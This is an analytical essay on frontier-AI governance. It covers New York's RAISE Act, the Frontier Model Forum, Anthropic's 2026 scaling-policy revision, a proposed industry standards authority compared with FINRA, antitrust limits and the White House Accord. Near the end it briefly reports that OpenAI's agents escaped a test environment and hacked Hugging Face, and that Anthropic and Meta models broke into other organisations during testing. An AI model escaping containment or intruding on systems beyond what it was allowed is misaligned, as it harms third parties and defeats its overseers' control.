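New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar plan. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's.

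### Inside the Frontier Model Forum

Much of the detailed advice on writing safety frameworks comes from the Frontier Model Forum. It looks a lot like the imaginary consortium of six developers, except that it doesn't impose a test on its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year, bringing the membership to six. On its *Membership* page, the Forum asks applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, take safety seriously and will contribute to its work.

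The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says that members' fees fund the organisation and that a board of their representatives oversees its executive director. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. The report lists six directors, one from each company. Most work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Neither document gives the board's voting rule. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised in 2023 to create an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report doesn't mention one.

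The Forum publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies meet every two months and have informed some of this work. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Such a consensus matters more now that SB 53 refers to industry consensus, because six companies can help define that term by reporting what they agree on.

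Another Forum brief sorts the results of biological tests into those developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep to themselves. Companies have good security reasons to keep some results private, but they also have commercial reasons to hide embarrassing ones, and the brief reflects their thinking. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to warn each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but the agreement is between member companies.

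Some of the Forum's work benefits people who have no part in running it. The Forum now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founders set up with philanthropic donors. One grant paid for a test of whether models can help solve practical problems in virus research. The test's 322 questions are available to regulators and academics as well as companies.

The Frontier Model Forum says it doesn't lobby, but it does send written comments to public bodies. Its list of these includes one on the US government's plans for AI and another on a draft federal standard for testing. Others can also respond to such consultations, so this is a fairly mild form of influence.

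All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral AI and xAI are not members, although xAI signed the Seoul commitments. No government, university, union or public-health body has a seat on the board. Three members now plan a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

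### Anthropic changes its promise

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the best-known part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The executive summary of the 2025 version had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) makes any delay depend largely on what competitors do.

| If Anthropic can't contain the risk and… | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
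|---|---|---|
| it has a clear lead | No training or deployment | Delay until it contains the risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| every close competitor has strong safeguards | No training or deployment | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| a close competitor has weak safeguards | No training or deployment, though a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

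The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Anthropic did promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need, including defences against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

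The collective-action problem in the last argument is real, but the argument depends on Anthropic's own judgement that it is more careful than its rivals. Each rival could believe the same about itself, in which case no company would stop.

Williams and Freund were mainly worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, a release without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old promise was firmer than the footnote made it.

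Even so, they ended up with a more positive view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic replaced the promise with a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

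These reports are a real improvement in transparency, and they could show outsiders when Anthropic goes ahead despite considering a risk high. But Anthropic writes them, decides what to redact and assesses its own progress. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who mustn't have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

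Anthropic also changes the policy through an internal procedure. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, which makes five in less than five months. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a biologist who had studied the February version might be relying on an outdated text by April.

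The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. If those commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, as Anthropic might argue, the promise not to deploy means very little. SB 53 also gives outsiders little help, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy therefore wouldn't automatically break the law.

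### Do companies keep their commitments?

Researchers have mostly had to answer this question from public documents. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study could credit only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero.

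*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that include how they obtained their training data and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the five Forum members in the sample finished in the middle. A company's promises are harder to check when it discloses little, but a high score doesn't show that it keeps them.

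In another 2025 study, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the promises themselves, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still fall far short of the criteria. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

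Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them, and there was no body that could decide who was right.

### Can legitimacy be rated?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares company commitments with five other arrangements. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities, including legitimacy and accountability.

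| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

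Rost's reason for the last row is that developers define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. He thinks publishing more information wouldn't solve this, because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on it.

The verdict is plausible, but the rubric mixes two tests of legitimacy. Its question is whether an arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept, while its description of a failing arrangement is that private actors use quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation. Anthropic published detailed reasons for version 3.0, so it might earn "strained" on the question. It would still be "failing" on the description, however much its reasons improved. If authorisation is what matters, as Grimm would argue, the rubric should have a separate question about it.

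The accountability ratings are also less precise than they look, because an arrangement is "strained" if it has no structured forum for debate but "failing" if it has no competent forum, and two careful people could rate the same facts differently. Rost gives little weight to SB 53, although the attorney general can now penalise a large developer for breaking the framework the law requires it to have. For developers under that law, "strained" seems fairer. As an example of a company weakening its policy, Rost cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision, but the much larger change in February 2026 would have supported his criticism better.

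Rost designed the framework, chose the cases and assigned every rating himself. He acknowledges this and calls for independent raters. He also warns that the arrangements for the most advanced AI tend to be the newest and weakest, so six cases can't show whether the low ratings are due to the technology or to the design of the institutions.

### Letting outsiders challenge a company

Many AI companies have invited the public to contribute to their rules. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, accept that such exercises can help but point out that the company usually chooses the participants, the questions and what to do with the answers, so it can leave out any question that threatens its business. A search for consensus can also hide disagreement,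 especially by people who didn't take part.

They propose that people outside a company should be able to challenge its decisions collectively, on three conditions. Affected groups need the means to organise. Power over AI has to be divided, so that the people who make a decision don't also control every check on it. And challengers need information from sources the company doesn't control.

For version 3.0, public-health groups might have received money to hire specialists and file a joint objection to the new terms on pausing. A panel that Anthropic couldn't dismiss might have suspended the change while it heard the groups. Auditors chosen by someone else could have checked the claim that competitors had weaker safeguards. The groups would not have had to agree with each other or with Anthropic about what was in the public interest.

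Dividing power inside a company may not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the formal power to remove him but lacked the support to sustain the decision. Cohen and Suzor accept that lawmakers would have to create some of the mechanisms they propose.

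A developer could object that a panel would slow down urgent safety changes and that well-funded groups would dominate it. The first problem can be solved simply by letting a company tighten its safeguards at once and allowing suspension only when it loosens them. The second is harder to solve, for the reasons Olson gave. Cohen and Suzor think the right amount of contestation depends on the system and its use, so they don't offer one design for every company. Even a good right to object leaves the company to write the first version of the rule.

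### Did the companies help lawmakers or constrain them?

Defenders of the early frameworks say the frameworks gave legislators something to adopt. Anthropic says the principles behind them informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, and Williams and Freund agree that they served as a foundation. In 2023 few legislators could have written a capability threshold, and companies had to try out the idea before anyone knew whether it would work. Legislators also added things that a voluntary framework can't supply, such as penalties and legal protection for whistleblowers.

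The objection is that companies decided what AI safety rules would look like before any legislature voted. They focused on catastrophic risks, let each developer choose its own threshold, and made publishing a safety framework the main duty. SB 53 keeps all three features. Once companies had staff, templates and Forum reports built around this model, any legislator who wanted a threshold set by law had to explain why the existing system was inadequate.

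The history gives the objection some support but doesn't prove that the frameworks caused the weaker laws. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and barred releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped its ban on such releases a year later. Many companies had openly opposed these rules, and ordinary lobbying and fear of losing investment could have produced both outcomes even if Anthropic had never published a policy.

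The frameworks probably did more good than harm while there was no law to displace. That defence is much weaker for thresholds, because a legislature can adopt a company's testing methods without letting the company decide how much danger the public should accept. California and New York adopted the methods but left out the promise to stop. The European code includes a version of that promise. Anthropic can withdraw its signature from the code, but it can't rewrite it on its own as it did with its scaling policy.

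## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its model, FINRA

A shared standards body could stop a developer from rewriting its safety promises on its own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning one, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry funds it and it makes and enforces rules for its members. But federal law requires brokers to join it, and a government agency can overrule its main decisions. The AI companies also wanted government oversight at first, but now reportedly plan to start without it.

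### How FINRA makes a rule

In 1938, Congress authorised private associations of brokers to regulate their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. It also licenses brokers, watches for market manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises FINRA.

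The history of one rule shows how this supervision works. Some brokerage firms with long records of misconduct had closed without paying investors who had won compensation. FINRA wanted the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" and make them set money aside for future claims.

1. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft and asked for comments.
2. In November 2020 it sent a revised version to the SEC with its reasons.
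3. The SEC published the proposal in December, invited comments of its own and opened a formal proceeding to examine the objections. FINRA amended the text.
4. The SEC approved the rule in July 2021, close to the end of the 240 days the law allows, and it took effect in January 2022.

The SEC can approve a FINRA rule only if the rule is consistent with the securities laws, and the SEC can change FINRA's existing rules without FINRA's agreement.

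This careful procedure didn't guarantee enforcement. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it isn't a neutral judge. The rule also let firms avoid the label by reducing their staff, which may explain part of the gap.

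### How FINRA punishes a broker

In 2006 John Saad, a broker in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he never took. FINRA's enforcement staff charged him, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry. He appealed to FINRA's internal appeal body, which upheld the bar, and then to the SEC, which did the same in 2010.

Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where judges from outside the industry twice made the SEC reconsider. In 2013 the court sent the case back because the SEC had ignored points in his favour, such as his employer having already dismissed him. It sent the case back again in 2017 so that the SEC could consider whether the bar protected investors or merely punished him. The court upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after the dispute over his expenses claim began.

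Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. Courts generally treat FINRA as private, so a broker under investigation usually can't refuse its questions by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

### What the US Constitution allows

American courts limit private delegation, a public authority's transfer of rule-making or enforcement power to a private body. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let the producers of two thirds of the coal set maximum working hours for all producers by agreement with the representatives of more than half the miners. The Supreme Court struck this down because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

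Congress then passed a different law, under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only assisted the commission, which kept the power to decide.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington applied the same distinction to FINRA. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm usually has to close, so a successful appeal may come too late to save it. The court held that expulsion before SEC review was probably unconstitutional and ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the firm had a chance to get a full review. The ruling was preliminary and dealt only with expulsion, so FINRA kept its other powers.

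The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company estimates how much the fund needs. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the Federal Communications Commission supervises the company and makes the final decision on how much the telephone companies pay.

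Suppose Congress required every developer to pass a biological test written by a consortium of six companies. If the consortium could set the threshold without approval, the law would look much like the one in *Carter Coal*. If a federal agency had to approve each threshold and could change it, Congress's law would probably survive. But if Congress passed no law, these cases wouldn't apply, because the consortium would not be using any power the government had given it, even though a developer could still lose its customers for failing the test. The constitutional limits therefore apply to the kind of body the AI companies first wanted, but mostly not to the one they are now reported to be planning.

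### From a government-backed plan to a private one

The plan followed a confrontation in June 2026, when the US government put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide. Anthropic restored access more than two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or protocol. Also in June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

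On 14 July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a different design, an industry-funded body under federal oversight. The body would test models before release and set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones without the developers' help, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

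The written proposal says the board would include independent experts. After interviewing Hassabis, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wants them to be the majority. The written version would allow a board with three independent members out of 11, which would leave the other eight in control.

The idea quickly gained support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside testing and an American-led body with international reach. By 17 July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the SEC would oversee the body, but according to a later account it would report to a Treasury official.

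The White House plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

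The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began talks on a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports working-group meetings since July. Altman said that the leading developers would have to create a standards body even without the government's support. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google.

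Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed the cooperation, but the name and most other details come from unnamed sources.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.

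The working group had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources and wanted more tests. If the authority ran its own tests, a developer might face two examiners with different thresholds. If the industry's examiner passed a model that the government's examiner had doubts about, the developer would publicise the more favourable result.

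The group had not settled membership either. It didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but the authority's benchmarks could bring them in later. They might then have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Büthe and Mattli found a similar early advantage in older standards bodies, but here three companies would also be designing the body.

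Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. Paul Christiano, who according to 李 sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was being considered as a scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Well-known outsiders could make the authority more independent, but only if the companies could not dismiss them or cut their budget after an unwelcome decision.

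A claim that the authority launched in October 2026 remains unconfirmed. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article on the companies' calls for regulation that Ya Libnan republished on 2 December, describes the voluntary White House accord of September but no new standards body. By then Amodei was asking for more than a private organisation could provide. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wanted the government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

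### What is missing from the FINRA model

| Step | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Federal law authorises it and the SEC registers it | Three companies create it |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Hassabis wants an independent majority, but nothing is settled |
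| New rules | Public comment, then SEC approval | No outside approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | Internal appeal, then the SEC, then a federal court | None described |
| Changing or ending it | The SEC can change its rules, and Congress can abolish it | Apparently up to the companies |

The most serious gap in the reported plan is that nobody outside the authority could reject its rules. Suppose the authority loosened its threshold for biological risk because its members were losing business to a rival abroad. It might choose to consult biologists, but it wouldn't need outside approval. FINRA would have to file a comparable change with the SEC and explain it in public. Anyone could object on the record, and the SEC could reject the change.

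The authority's lack of penalties is almost as important. A brokerage that leaves FINRA can no longer do most of its business, whereas a developer that left the authority might lose only some prestige. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as arguing that comparable international bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force, worked because ignoring their standards had real consequences.

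The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, on the White House accord, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that break public promises. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that publicly claimed to follow the authority's rules. But the FTC could enforce only what the developer had promised, and could not require it to promise more.

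Some of these gaps might close before the launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes the useful suggestion that AI companies pay for shared testing tools rather than fund whoever defines "safe". This would weaken their influence over the threshold, but someone else would have to fund the work of setting it, and governments and charities also have some interests in AI.

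### Is it a cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as accepting that AI needs rules, but he disputes who should draft them, who should have a say and who stands to benefit.

Fixed costs give smaller companies one reason to worry. If a full set of tests cost $5 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it on the tests, while one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a similar objection to Amodei's proposals for legislation, although he had earlier seen merit in Hassabis's.

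Hassabis replies that any model below the frontier benchmarks would be exempt. That would help most start-ups with the cost, but it wouldn't help a company whose customers had come to see the "frontier" label as a sign of quality, especially if its largest rivals had chosen the benchmarks.

American antitrust law already deals with companies that misuse safety standards. In 1980 an association that wrote a widely adopted electrical code was about to approve plastic pipes for wiring. Its rules did not stop makers of steel pipes from recruiting 230 people to join and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to protect one of the steel pipe makers from an antitrust claim, even though many governments had made the code law.

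Courts usually tolerate joint standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, so an honest test for biological risk would probably be lawful. A coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models would make a similar argument, with stronger evidence of danger but also a large financial interest in slowing their rivals.

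Government supervision could reduce this legal risk. The New York Stock Exchange cut off a broker's connections to its members without a hearing, and in 1963 it lost the resulting antitrust case, partly because no agency could review its decision. In 1975 it won an antitrust case about fixed commissions because the SEC had direct power to regulate them and had used it. The AI companies would have a weaker defence if they gave up public oversight, unless Congress exempted them from antitrust law.

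Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, has objected to antitrust exemptions. A narrow exemption for sharing information about dangerous capabilities seems reasonable, because one developer's warning can protect every developer's users. An exemption for joint decisions on when to release models would be much riskier. It should at least require a public agency to approve each decision and set an expiration date.

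### The record of self-regulation in finance

Graham Steele raised an objection based on finance in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. One of the critics' best examples comes from the history of the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's main predecessor.

In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many leading shares on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between the buying and selling price therefore rarely fell below 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to act on signs of coordination among its members. The association agreed to spend another $100 million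 on supervision over five years.

This episode counts against trusting an industry to police itself, but it also shows why FINRA's public supervisor, the SEC, matters. The SEC could investigate the association and demand reforms. Under the current plan, no agency would have comparable powers over the AI authority.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The ratings agencies had a reason to please their customers. The AI authority could have the same incentive, because it would depend on so few payers that losing even one could seriously damage its budget.

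### Independence from the White House

The strongest case for keeping the government out is the president's power over federal agencies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2026. A president could dismiss an AI regulator for refusing to approve a favoured company's model, or for approving a disfavoured company's model.

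The fear is plausible. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned in July after about three months.

Gadinis wants an independent organisation to write the standards and separate auditors to check that developers follow them, as in accounting. He recalls that the international accounting committee was a club run by the profession until the SEC said it would not recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. Its successor had full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation.

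This is a good argument against direct political control, but it doesn't support the reported AI plan very well. Gadinis would make the standard-setter independent of the companies as well as the president. Accounting reform also depended on a public agency strong enough to demand it. Three AI companies could voluntarily copy the finished structure, but nobody could refuse them recognition if they didn't.

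Gadinis's argument also conflicts with the cases on private delegation. A public authority has to control any AI standard that legally binds companies, and after *Slaughter* that authority will normally answer to the president. A body fully independent of the White House can only persuade companies or rely on their customers. Congress could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for rejecting a standard and allowing the standard-setter to appeal to a court. Political interference would then at least be visible and open to challenge.

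### Speed and expertise

Defenders of a private body also argue that government is too slow and lacks the necessary skills. FINRA's rule on restricted firms took 27 months from first draft to approval, and a frontier test could become useless in that time. A private body can pay salaries closer to those at the developers whose models it examines.

Expertise is a good reason to let specialists design the tests, but those specialists don't have to work for the companies. The argument about speed is better, because a regulator that discovers a new kind of attack can't wait two years to test for it. But, as with changes to company frameworks, Congress could require advance approval only for looser tests. Without a supervisor, a private body could loosen a test as quickly as it tightened one.

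Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but, according to Kahn, wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis's proposal would make testing compulsory only once the tests had proved "effective and robust", so without a timetable the companies could always say that the tests weren't ready.

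### Developers and users in other countries

FINRA's claim over foreign brokers rests on protecting American customers. A London firm that wants those customers generally has to follow American rules. The AI authority would have a similar claim over a Chinese developer if Congress made its test a condition of selling in the United States. Until then it would have almost no power over foreign companies. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to cooperate, and that China has called instead for a global organisation open to every country. A government that built a model for its own army wouldn't need access to the American market.

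Foreign users are in an even weaker position. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's proposal gives African governments no voice in deciding which models reach their markets. If the authority's test blocked answers that a vaccine researcher in Nairobi needed, she would have no Kenyan official on the board to complain to, and no member of the US Congress would need her vote.

The comparison with accounting also fails here. Countries can refuse an international accounting standard, as the European Union partly did with IAS 39, but a frontier model released in California can affect people everywhere within days. A foreign government can ban the model, but it can't stop somebody in another country from using it to design a weapon.

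Some governments are unlikely to leave frontier AI standards to an American body. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia announced plans on 10 November for compulsory rules, with independent evaluation and a new regulator. The Australian government has not published a bill or said which models the rules would cover. If it goes ahead, Australians will at least have a regulator whose powers their own parliament can change. A poorer country could pass the same law, but a developer might find it cheaper to withdraw its model than to comply.

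## The White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles

In late 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord with six companies, and King Charles III brought developers together to agree on the Dumfries House Principles. Both are sets of company promises backed by a head of state but not by legislation. They followed several accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed their models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

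### Four layers of control

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. The accord is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits that each company should have. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for all four layers, according to CNA (2026).

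| Layer | What each company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
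| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the order is odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

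The accord leaves most of the important details open. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the accord doesn't specify what auditors must test, who qualifies as an auditor, or how independent of the company auditors must be. Companies don't have to publish the results, and no agency supervises them. The board committee has no stated duty to delay a release if the auditor finds a serious problem.

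The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two companies with very different limits on how much their models may help with biological weapons could both pass. The audits could also differ greatly, because one auditor might spend weeks trying to get dangerous answers from the model while another might only read the records of the company's own tests.

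The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are already planning a separate standards body. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

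The accord has no penalties of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for years it has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) gives the FTC's three-part test for deception: a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be material to the consumer's decision.

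Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards when it never hired one, and a family buys a subscription partly because of this claim. The FTC would have a fairly simple case. The case would be much harder if the developer had hired a small firm that spent two days reading documents and approved everything, because the claim would be literally true and the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expect more from an "independent" audit.

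The accord's wording could also cause difficulty. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Its author used to negotiate binding agreements for CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investments, and says any government lawyer would strike those words out. The criticism is fair, but the accord ends more firmly by stating that each company is committed to the controls and audits. The December agreement to hire an auditor by a fixed date is firmer still.

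The deception test also protects only customers whom a company has misled, and the victims of a biological attack may never have been customers. If a developer openly announced that it had dropped its audits, those people would be in more danger even though nobody had deceived them. The remedy is also weak. For a first deception, the FTC can usually only order a company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Individuals can't sue under the federal law, though many states have similar laws that let them.

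Enforcement also depends on the administration's priorities. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dual approach in which the FTC is less willing to punish companies for what their AI products can do but still pursues false claims about those products. A lie about an audit would be such a claim, so the Rytr case doesn't rule out enforcement of the accord, but it shows that a new majority at the FTC can undo an order.

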